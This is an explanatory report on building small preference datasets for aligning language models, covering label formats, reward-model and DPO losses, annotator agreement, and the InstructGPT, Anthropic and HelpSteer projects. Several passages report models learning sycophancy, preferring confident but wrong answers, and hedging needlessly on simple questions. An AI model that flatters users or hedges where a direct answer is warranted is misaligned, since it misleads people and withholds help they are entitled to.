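# Collecting preference data on a small budget to align a language model

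## What a preference dataset contains and what it trains

A preference dataset consists of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt and two responses to it, with the better response labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use this data after a language model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to imitate example answers to instructions. At that stage the model can hold a conversation, but it may still pad its answers, flatter the user or state guesses as facts. Training on preference pairs moves it towards the kind of response that people pick when they compare two. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though one popular method does not use reinforcement learning and much of the feedback now comes from other models.

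In this report, a small dataset has a few hundred to about ten thousand pairs. The people running the project can read much of it themselves. They start with a model that already follows instructions and use the pairs to train it further.

### One complete pair

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes a short example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many models' answers.

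| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "Do you know who the South African president is?" |
| Chosen | "As of my last update, Cyril Ramaphosa is the President of South Africa." A further sentence advises the user to check a recent source, since offices change hands. (GPT-4) |
| Rejected | "Jacob Zuma" (Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model) |

*Dataset formats and types*, part of Hugging Face's manual for the open-source training library TRL, lists three columns for a preference record: prompt, chosen and rejected.

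The record doesn't include the reason for the choice. GPT-4's answer names a different president, but it is also longer, more polite and more cautious, and training can reinforce any of these differences. If the longer answer is preferred in most of a thousand pairs, the model may well learn to write longer answers. It therefore helps to store who labelled each pair, which response came first on the screen, and which model wrote each response, even though the trainer doesn't need this information.

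### Why compare

Annotators, the people who label the pairs, could instead write ideal answers for the model to imitate, but Liu and colleagues argue that writing is slow and that no single response is correct for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. Lambert adds in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, for both people and models.

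Annotators could also score each response by itself, say from 1 to 5. The advantage of comparing is less certain here. The usual argument for it is that people use scales differently, so one annotator's 4 may be another's 3 even when both agree on which response is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and video games, and found comparisons easier than scores "in some domains". It would take testing to know whether this also holds for long written answers.

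Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students label the same 720 pairs of responses both by comparing the two responses and by scoring each one alone. Two students labeled each pair. When comparing, the students agreed on the verdict (first, second or no preference) 59% of the time. When the researchers inferred the preference from the scores, the students agreed 54% of the time. After correction for chance, agreement was nearly equal, at 0.40 for comparing and 0.38 for scoring. This is one modest experiment with deliberately vague instructions, but it shows no sign that comparing is easier or produces cleaner labels.

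Comparing two responses and scoring them separately don't measure quite the same thing either. A student's comparison matched the same student's separate scores on only 60% of pairs. Similarly, in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored responses both side by side and alone, and the two sets of scores implied inconsistent preferences in 58% of 500 comparisons.

The evidence is mixed on judge models, which are language models that label or score responses in place of a person. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how reliably a single judge model can rank AI systems, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When six current judge models gave scores from 0 to 5, reliability had a ceiling between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the set of questions, and adding more questions could not raise it. With comparisons instead of scores, the ceiling rose to 0.986. But a system won 8.6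 percentage points more often when its response came first, an effect called position bias.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote responses that a judge model had ranked lower, making them sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared two responses directly, and in 9% when it scored them separately. The judges were open models from 2024, so the rates are probably different for current models. These results are compatible with Anand's, because Anand measured whether judges agree about whole systems over many questions, and judges that share a bias toward confident prose can agree very well.

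The main reason to collect comparisons is that the training methods take pairs as input. Cleaner labels are a weaker reason. A small team can have annotators compare responses, but it should vary the order of the responses and check whether style is swaying the annotators' choices.

### Label formats

| Format | What the annotator records | What training usually receives |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | First or second | One pair |
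| Graded scale | Direction and strength, e.g. "much better" | One pair, often without the strength |
| Tie option | First, second or no difference | A pair, a half-and-half label, or nothing |
| Ranking | An order over several responses | One pair for every two responses in the order |
| Thumbs up or down | A verdict on a single response | One response with a yes or no |

Binary choice is the simplest format for preference data and discards the most information. A response that corrects dangerous medical advice and one that corrects a spelling mistake each count as one win. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm that sees only such wins can always find the model its developers would like best, because better responses to one prompt can come at the expense of worse responses to another, and the data don't show how much each change matters. In one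 of the paper's training runs, 27% of prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start.

To measure how strongly annotators preferred one response to another, one study asked how much they would pay for the better one and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. A model trained on these amounts predicted further amounts with 56% less error than one trained on plain choices. This comparison is a little circular because the second model never saw an amount, but it does show that the amounts are more than noise. The annotators reported that each item took 6 to 10% longer, so a small project can reasonably record preference strength even if it has no immediate use for it.

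A graded scale is a more familiar way to do so. Lambert gives a five-point version, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point version from Anthropic's early work, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Anthropic still reduced those eight points to a binary label before it trained a reward model.

Ties are common enough to plan for. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students declared no preference in 20% of their labels when they had that option. Without it, annotators have to pick a winner arbitrarily. Judge models seem especially prone to picking arbitrary winners. When Tripathi and colleagues tested judges on responses designed to be equal in quality, the judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of comparisons, but gave equal scores in 85 to 93% when they scored the responses separately. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found that judges named winners between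 responses whose average scores differed by 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 10, and many of those verdicts flipped when the comparison was repeated. Christiano and colleagues handled ties well by letting annotators mark two clips as equally good, which entered the training data as half a win for each, or as impossible to compare, which kept the clips out of the data.

Ranking saves reading time because an annotator who orders four responses produces six pairs. These pairs are far from independent, since one careless judgment about a single response can spoil three of them. Thumbs up or down ratings are even easier to collect, because users can give them while using a product. Each rating covers one response, with no alternative to compare it to, but some training methods accept such data, including Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). The TRL library can convert pairs into single ratings but can't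 convert ratings into pairs, so a team unsure which method it will use is safer collecting pairs.

### From labels to a training signal

Suppose every response has a hidden score, its reward *r*. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that an annotator prefers the first response to the second:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

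Here *x* is the prompt and the *y*s are the responses. A reward difference of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or a 73% chance that the annotator picks the first response. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work in a similar way. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding 10 to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, and a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself.

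A reward model estimates these hidden scores. It is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where *y_w* is the chosen response (the winner) and *y_l* the rejected one:

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If a reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, its loss on that pair is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the rejected response scores 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. In classic RLHF, the language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

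Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. The ideal outcome of that penalised training has a known mathematical form, and one can rearrange it to express the reward through the language model's own probabilities. The reward of a response is then β times the logarithm of a ratio (how probable the response is under the trained model, divided by how probable it was under the starting model) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so that awkward term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

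$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here *g(y)* is the logarithm of that ratio, written as a difference, and it measures how much training has raised the log-probability of a response *y*. π_θ is the model being trained, π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the starting model, and β controls how closely π_θ must stay to π_ref.

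If β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 0.5 and lowered that of the rejected response by 1.5, the difference in the square brackets is 2. Multiplying by β gives 0.2, σ(0.2) is 0.55, and the loss is 0.60. Before training, the two models were identical, so the difference was 0 and the loss was 0.69. Training has made the chosen response about seven times more probable relative to the rejected one, but has reduced the loss by only about 0.1.

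The loss would also be 0.60 if the log-probability of the chosen response had fallen by 1 and that of the rejected response had fallen by 3. DPO widens the gap between the two, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen response becomes more probable.

The formula also gives each pair a weight in training, which Rafailov and colleagues show is proportional to how wrongly the model currently orders the two responses, judged by the label. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The pair in the example above has a weight of 0.45, and a pair that the model firmly orders the other way has a weight close to 1. This concentrates training on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. But the formula treats a mislabeled pair the same way as a correctly labeled pair that the model gets wrong, so mislabeled pairs gain weight as the model improves. Christiano and colleagues addressed a similar problem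 in their reward model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the probability the model can assign to any label to 95%.

None of these formulas includes a measure of truth, so the chosen response may be better than its rival and still be wrong. Whitfill and Slocum show a pair in which the preferred answer traces the term "nuclear family" to the structure of the atom. That etymology looks doubtful, since "nucleus" meant a kernel or core long before physicists borrowed it, but the answer was fuller and more formal than the other one.

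Pairs in which both answers are wrong can still be useful. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024) trained models to prefer the less wrong answer in such pairs and reports 7% more correct answers afterwards. But if someone later trains a model to imitate the chosen responses on their own, the model will also learn their mistakes.

### The stages of a pipeline

A project starts with prompts, which determine what topics the comparisons can cover. A dataset without medical questions gives a model little guidance on answering them.

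Models then generate candidate responses to each prompt, and two of these are chosen for comparison. Ideally the candidates are on-policy, meaning that the model being trained, or a closely related one, wrote them. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly refers to output from the very latest version of the model, but Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use it more loosely, for the current family of models. Models have different writing habits, and if the starting model would never write either response, the comparison covers a choice it never has to make. Lambert considers on-policy data important but admits that the need for it "is not well documented".

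If a prompt has more than two candidates, someone has to select a pair. The baseline is to choose at random. Christiano and colleagues instead trained several reward models and picked the clips on which these disagreed most, but in some tasks this made the results worse. For certain prompts, a rule can both build the pair and label it. For example, a correct solution to a mathematics problem is preferred to an incorrect one, and if the prompt demands a poem in which every sentence starts with "g", a poem that does so is preferred to one the same model wrote without that restriction.

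For everything else, annotators or a judge model label the pairs, and the team checks the labels. One check uses gold labels, which the project's own experts have settled with care: the team slips these items in among the others and sees who misses them. Another is to have two annotators label the same items. Raw agreement is the share of items on which they give the same label. It flatters the annotators, because two people who flip coins will agree on half of all binary choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

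$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the raw agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If two annotators agree on 80% of pairs and each picks the first response half of the time, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. If they still agree on 80% of pairs but each picks the first response 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.68 and kappa drops to 0.38. Showing the two responses in random order keeps the labels balanced, which makes kappa easier to interpret.

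In Dsouza and Kovatchev's comparisons, students chose the first response 43% of the time, the second 37%, and "no preference" 20%, so chance agreement was about 0.36. Raw agreement was 0.59, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. They report 0.40 because they use a weighted kappa, which counts "first" against "no preference" as a smaller disagreement than "first" against "second". Kappas from different projects are comparable only if the label options and the weighting match.

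After the checks, the team trains the model and tests it on pairs set aside beforehand. The simplest measure is how often the trained model (or the reward model) ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) defines this as the probability of agreement under one particular distribution of pairs, and warns against reading it as a complete measure of alignment. A small test set also makes the result imprecise. With 300 held-out pairs, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The held-out responses were also written before training, so it makes sense to have people compare fresh responses from the model before and after training.

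### Why many new teams skip human data

Lambert observes that many people starting RLHF for a new team or project use judge models or ready-made reward models instead of human labels. His reasons are mostly practical. Collecting human data at the usual scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and half a million is a smaller vendor contract. Vendors serve their large customers first. Much of the early data is thrown away while the vendor and the customer work out what they want. The training code has to be ready when the data arrives, or the responses become outdated as the model changes. Teams also have few examples to follow, since as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

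It is still unsettled whether synthetic preference labels are as good as human ones. In his course slides, Lambert calls the evidence mixed, with academic work finding the two comparable. The mix of human and synthetic labels used for the latest commercial models is not public.

Most of these obstacles come from contracting with a vendor, which a project of a few thousand pairs can avoid. A single graduate class compared all 720 of Dsouza and Kovatchev's pairs twice, at a little over forty pairs per student, after an hour of training. The researchers did not define "quality" for the students because they wanted to see how interpretations varied, but a team that wants to change a model in a particular direction has to define it.

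## InstructGPT: writing instructions and choosing annotators

OpenAI wrote such a definition for InstructGPT, a set of models it made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. GPT-3 had learned to continue text and often didn't do what users asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI chose its annotators and includes part of the guide they worked from. Lambert still uses that guide as his example of such instructions.

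The project covered about 33,000 prompts, well beyond a small budget. But only about 40 contractors did the labelling, and a small team can copy most of what OpenAI did with them. The results were good for the time. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, although part of that gain came from example answers the contractors had written.

### Screening

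OpenAI found candidates through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and screened them in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive content in prompts and responses that the researchers had already labelled. They ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. They wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the answers from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this last step to help assemble a team that could spot problems in many areas.

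The pass marks were about 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. OpenAI treated them as soft cutoffs, which makes sense for a short test. A candidate who would agree with the researchers on 75% of all possible items could easily score anywhere from 63% to 87% on a test of 50 items.

OpenAI kept the team of contractors small so that its researchers could talk often with people who did the work full-time. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and revised any instructions that confused people. All 19 contractors who replied to a survey agreed that the instructions were clear. Of these respondents, 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi, 17% were American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model learned the preferences of this group and of the researchers who wrote the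 instructions. In a project with only five annotators, each person's preferences would influence the model even more.

### The guide and its order of priorities

OpenAI asked annotators to judge whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. It defined each word in the guide and added examples of behaviour.

| Criterion | Definition | Some of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Follows the user's intention and helps with the task | Answer the question the user meant to ask. Don't ramble. Don't assume that "football" means American football. |
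| Truthful | Is accurate and doesn't mislead | Add nothing to a summary that the source lacks. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, correct the premise. |
| Harmless | Causes no harm to people, property, the environment or important institutions | Give no bad real-world advice. Write no violent or sexual content unless the user asks for it. |

The most useful part of the instructions covers conflicts between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In the published version, truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness. An annotator should prefer the more helpful response only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not for a task in a high-stakes area such as medicine, law or loan applications. If two responses are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, the annotator ranks the one more likely to hurt the user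 lower, or ranks them equally if it's unclear which one that is. For other borderline cases, annotators asked themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

However, OpenAI used this version only for its final evaluations. When annotators labelled the training data, they put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues write that the evaluation order reflects what they really cared about. They put helpfulness first in training because teaching a model to refuse requests raised questions they left for later. The right amount of caution depends on the application, and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests. The trained models usually did what users asked, even when that could cause harm. When prompted to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models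 of the same size.

A team that labels training data with the published guide therefore departs from what OpenAI did, and would probably get a more cautious model. For a small project, the simplest choice is to use the same order of priorities for the training labels and the final test. Otherwise, the team would test the model against a standard that contradicts its training data.

### Ranking four to nine responses

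Annotators saw between four and nine responses to each prompt. They scored each one from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked the whole set. Early in the project they also judged whether a response was "potentially harmful". This took too much guesswork about how someone would use the text, so OpenAI switched to narrower questions.

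A ranking of *K* responses contains one comparison for every two of them:

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Ranking nine responses therefore gives 36 comparisons, while ranking four gives six. Across 33,000 prompts, that makes roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which OpenAI dropped. A small team that wants 3,000 pairs could get them from 500 prompts with four responses each.

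Since pairs from one ranking aren't independent, those 3,000 would provide less information than 3,000 pairs from separate prompts. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, fitting the training examples too closely and predicting new ones worse. They solved this by treating all comparisons from one prompt as a single training example. A small team should also keep all pairs from one prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data. OpenAI went further and split by user, so no customer's prompts appeared on both sides.

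### Agreement with and without screening

The annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data. They agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time.

The second group tested whether InstructGPT pleased only the people who had trained it. These new annotators preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training annotators did. The researchers also divided the training annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the annotators they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The reward models had therefore mostly learned preferences that the annotators shared.

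The unscreened group agreed more than the screened group, so these figures are not evidence that screening raises agreement. But the two groups may have labelled different material, and OpenAI screened mainly for sensitivity to harmful content, which an overall agreement rate barely measures. A small team should probably test candidates on the behaviour it wants to change and not expect a general entrance test to produce consistent labels.

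### Close supervision in 2020

OpenAI began working closely with annotators because an earlier project had disappointing results. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale AI handled quality control, and the researchers checked the labels on two tasks afterwards. Annotators and researchers agreed on only 44% of items in one task and 38% in the other, summarization. Annotators were picking the best of four responses, so chance agreement would be 25%, but the actual rates were still poor. The resulting models wrote summaries that the annotators liked but the researchers did not.

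A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had annotators compare summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit. This time the researchers supervised the work themselves:

1. They first compared many summaries on their own. They then hired a few annotators to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and only after that drafted a guide for a larger group.
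2. New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of items. For some items they saw immediately which summary the researchers had picked, and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.
3. Before reading the original post, annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might miss. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale.
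4. Each annotator got 10 to 20% of their items from a shared pool, and the researchers could show them where they had disagreed with others.
5. The researchers labelled some items themselves throughout the project. They held office hours and occasional video calls, and dismissed the weakest annotators.
6. Most batches contained comparisons between one fixed model's summaries and those written by the posts' authors. A change in how often the model won would have revealed that the annotators' standards were drifting, but the rate stayed about the same.

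The guide listed six qualities in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. It contained no firm rules for trading one against another. Annotators were supposed to learn how to do this from practice and feedback.

One pair of summaries shows how hard it could be to choose the better one. A woman whose mother had left her when she was 14 was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, and was also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both problems but included a false claim that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but covered only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the first and three chose the second.

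Annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on the subset with the most researcher labels. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. That 73% is also close to the pass mark OpenAI later set for InstructGPT candidates. Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time across the training data.

When researchers discussed items with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that many disagreements arise because one person noticed something the other overlooked. Some researchers may have given in to a persuasive colleague, though, so this doesn't prove that 95% of the items had a clear answer.

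Removing suspect labels afterwards worked less well. The reward model did not improve when the researchers left out annotators with poor agreement, and keeping low-confidence labels was better than dropping them. A small team has even fewer labels to spare, so discussing disagreements is probably a better use of its time than deleting labels.

### Annotators' own judgement at Anthropic

Anthropic took a much looser approach and largely let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), annotators chatted with a model about anything they liked. At every turn they saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

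The researchers also did little to select annotators. Most came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers found that roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data, and read samples of their conversations. They kept working with people whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, because they guessed that good writers would also be good judges. They didn't select anyone for agreement, but they left out comparisons where the annotator had expressed only the weakest preference.

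Bai and colleagues give two reasons for this approach. Human feedback is most valuable where people have strong intuitions that they can't easily put into rules. They also hoped that a large and diverse dataset would be about as useful for the money as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

When the researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time, which they call poor. But their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. Training seems to have averaged out some of the annotators' individual noise, as the researchers had hoped. That model was trained on about 140,000 comparisons, though, and a project with 3,000 can't count on the same effect.

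Averaging also doesn't correct mistakes that most annotators share. Although the researchers had told annotators that "lying isn't helpful", the annotators often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, which they could have checked with one click. The reward models made similar mistakes. In one test item about American presidential elections, they strongly preferred a fluent, detailed answer with several errors to one that admitted ignorance.

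Anthropic's annotators had one advantage over OpenAI's: they had written the prompts and knew what they wanted, while OpenAI's contractors had to infer a stranger's intention from the text. But people who judge answers to their own questions may reward a model for agreeing with them. Lambert lists as an open question whether the same person should write the prompts and judge the answers.

### Detailed rules or free judgement

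| Project | Guidance | Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Ranked criteria, training, regular feedback | Annotators with researchers | 77% |
| | | Annotators with each other | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Detailed guide, chat room | Screened annotators with each other | 72.6% |
| | | Unscreened annotators with each other | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Mostly the annotators' own definitions | Annotators with researchers | 63% |

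The fairest comparison is between the 77% and the 63%, since both measure how often annotators agreed with researchers. If each position wins half the time, these figures correspond to a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 and 0.26, so the gap is larger than it looks. Some of the gap surely comes from the tasks, because checking a two-sentence summary against a post is easier than judging an open conversation on any subject. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their 320 items were an unrepresentative sample. Isolating the effect of the guide would require giving different instructions to two groups who label the same items, and none of these projects did that.

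Annotation rules can also make a model worse. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately, though the pumpkin would almost certainly burst. The researchers suspect the hedging arose partly because they had instructed annotators to reward modesty about what one knows. Annotators following their own taste might have preferred a direct answer.

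Even so, detailed rules suit a small project better. A small team usually wants to change a few specific behaviours, and it has too few labels to average out forty annotators' different definitions of "helpful". It can write firm rules for those behaviours and leave the rest to the annotators' judgement. Someone should then read the first hundred or so chosen responses for side effects such as hedging. A rule that causes side effects will cause them consistently, so high agreement between annotators will not reveal the problem.

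### Reviewer guides in 2026

OpenAI still employs people to do this work. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) describes leaked instruction guides for hundreds of contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors read a user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. According to the guides, responses should give accurate help in a clear, natural and suitably warm style. OpenAI also uses the reviews to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users or agree with them) and to stop it presenting itself as human.

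In 2022, OpenAI's contractors also had to infer the user's intention, but the 2026 reviewers write it down as a separate step. A project with a small budget can copy this step, which helps explain disagreements. If two annotators summarise the request differently, the prompt is ambiguous. If their summaries match but they choose different responses, the guide probably lacks a rule.

The InstructGPT excerpt does not address sycophancy. Lambert notes that teams often do not think to include such biases in the criteria they give annotators. He also warns of prefix bias, where the opening words of a response influence the choice too much. A team can at least use its guide to tell annotators to read each response to the end.

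### Using real users' prompts

Real prompts show what people ask a chatbot, but they also contain things people told it in confidence. The reviewers in Cox's article don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of a user's earlier conversations, which can include where the person may live. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private. Before reviewers see the text, OpenAI runs it through Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details, but acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references. Under the guides, reviewers should escalate anything with personal information or a possible safety concern.

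For InstructGPT, OpenAI used only prompts from the Playground, its page for trying out models, and not from customers' working products. It notified users that it might train on their prompts, and it filtered personal information out of the training set. A small team should treat these precautions as about the minimum. Annotators may still recognise the situation described in a prompt without names, especially if they work at the same company as the users.

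OpenAI used a safer method at the start of the project, before it had suitable prompts from users. One contractor read customers' applications for access and turned them into task descriptions with the specifics removed. Other contractors then wrote prompts to fit the descriptions. These prompts are worded less naturally than those of real users, but their topics are realistic and the annotators don't see anyone's private text.

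### Pairs as a by-product of writing prompts

Experts can also produce preference pairs while looking for prompts that a model handles badly. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* for a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. The framework sets out principles for good answers but leaves most verdicts open. For example, an answer should separate facts from moral judgements and distinguish views that scholars broadly share from those they dispute.

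Seven experts worked on the data for about a year. An expert typed in a question, saw answers from three models side by side, and labelled each one great, acceptable or unacceptable. If none was unacceptable, the question was dropped. Otherwise the expert wrote a better answer, edited an existing one or approved one unchanged. The team then paired the preferred answer with each unacceptable one, which produced 5,386 pairs from 2,243 questions without a separate round of labelling. In 91% of the pairs, the preferred answer came from an expert.

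To test the data, the researchers trained a small model with and without it, and the three senior experts compared the results on 150 new questions. They clearly preferred the model trained on the experts' answers alone, choosing it in 51% of judgements and the old model in 14%. Adding the preference pairs brought little further improvement. The senior experts preferred the model with pairs in 28% of judgements and the one without in 21%, a difference that could be due to chance.

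The pairs weren't necessarily bad. They made up only about 3% of the preference data in that training run, and many of the chosen answers had already been used in the previous stage. But a team with little expert time should consider training on the experts' answers first and treating the pairs as a bonus.

The experts also agreed very little on individual questions. Their Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two people, was 0.14 overall and 0.04 for the comparison that tested the pairs. This may be partly because they had four options, including "tie" and "both fail", and some of the models were very similar. But these experts had led the work on the framework, so even a carefully written text doesn't guarantee that its readers will make the same choices. Annotators also need worked examples and regular discussion.

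### A specimen instruction

The page below is an invented example for a small project to improve a cooking assistant. Its one-line summary of the request follows OpenAI's 2026 guides, and its exception for small errors follows the InstructGPT guide.

> **ILLUSTRATION: Choosing the better cooking answer**
>
> **Goal.** The assistant should give answers that a home cook can use straight away. At the moment it pads its answers and hedges on simple questions.
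>
> **Task.** Read the question and write one line on what the person wants. Read both answers to the end, then choose the better one. Look up any claim about food safety that you aren't sure of.
>
> **Priorities, most important first.**
> 1. The answer is safe and correct.
> 2. It answers the question the person meant to ask.
> 3. It is short and clear.
>
> Move to the next priority only if the answers are about equal on the one above. However, a much more useful answer can win despite a small error if the error can't make anyone ill or ruin the dish. Give no credit for length, compliments or a confident tone.
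>
> **Ties.** Choose "tie" if you would be equally happy to get either answer, or if both are bad and neither is more likely to do harm. Don't choose it just because a pair is difficult.
>
> **Example 1.** Someone asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Answer A suggests about six minutes in boiling water, then cooling the egg under the tap. Answer B explains over three paragraphs that the time depends on the egg's size, its temperature and the altitude, but doesn't give one. *Choose A.* B is correct, but the person still doesn't know when to take the egg out.
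>
> **Example 2.** Someone left cooked rice on the counter overnight and wants to fry it. Answer A says that thorough frying will make it safe and adds a good recipe. Answer B says only to throw the rice away. *Choose B.* It is curt and gives no reason, but it is the safe answer. Frying kills bacteria, but it may not destroy a toxin they have already made.
>
> **Flag the item and skip it** if it contains a name, an address or other private details, if the person may be in danger, if you can't tell what they want, or if you can't check a claim that decides your choice. Add a short note saying why. We discuss flagged items every Friday and add the useful ones to this page.

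## HelpSteer: several labels per pair and what to do with disagreement

Two annotators who follow the same clear instructions will still often choose different responses. NVIDIA pays at least three people to label each pair, then discards outlying labels and pairs with too much disagreement. Two papers describe this method, each with an open dataset. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ended up with 7,118 pairs in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which is within reach of a small project. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 pairs for *HelpSteer3-Preference* and hired specialists for science, code and languages other than English.

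### Six steps and a written reason

In both projects, three to five people labelled each pair independently. They marked one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other. The scale had no midpoint, because NVIDIA wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. Annotators could avoid choosing only by marking "neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless.

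The HelpSteer2 guide ties each step to things an annotator can check:

| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | The responses are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. The difference is minor or a matter of taste. |
| Better | One response is clearly better, but the other is still acceptable. |
| Much better | One response is correct, or follows all the instructions, and the other doesn't. |

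Annotators prioritize instruction-following, then correctness, formatting and clarity. If two responses tie on all of these, they choose the shorter one. A small team could copy this last rule because it gives every annotator the same way to break ties and works against the habit of rewarding length.

Each annotator also wrote a short justification, of 10 to 50 words in HelpSteer3. The justifications were of little use for training. A model trained to write a justification before naming the better response scored 88.1% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while one trained only to name the better response scored 90.0%. The justifications are more useful to the people running the project, who can read them when annotators disagree.

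For HelpSteer3, science annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators had worked as software engineers, and multilingual annotators were fluent in the language. More than 6,400 people took part. They could search the web but not use language models. One vendor supplied the annotators for English and code, and another supplied those for other languages. The first vendor's annotators mostly chose "better", while the second's hedged more. NVIDIA doesn't know whether the difference came from the annotators' training or from easier prompts. Such differences are a reason to compare how often each group uses each step of the rating scale before pooling their labels.

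### From several labels to one

NVIDIA gives the six steps values from -3 to 3, without 0, and combines the labels as follows:

1. Keep the three labels that agree most and drop the others.
2. Discard the pair if those three labels are more than 2 points apart. For example, -3, -1, 2 and 3 reduce to -1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points.
3. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number. If the result is 0, as with -1, -1 and 1, leave the pair out of training.

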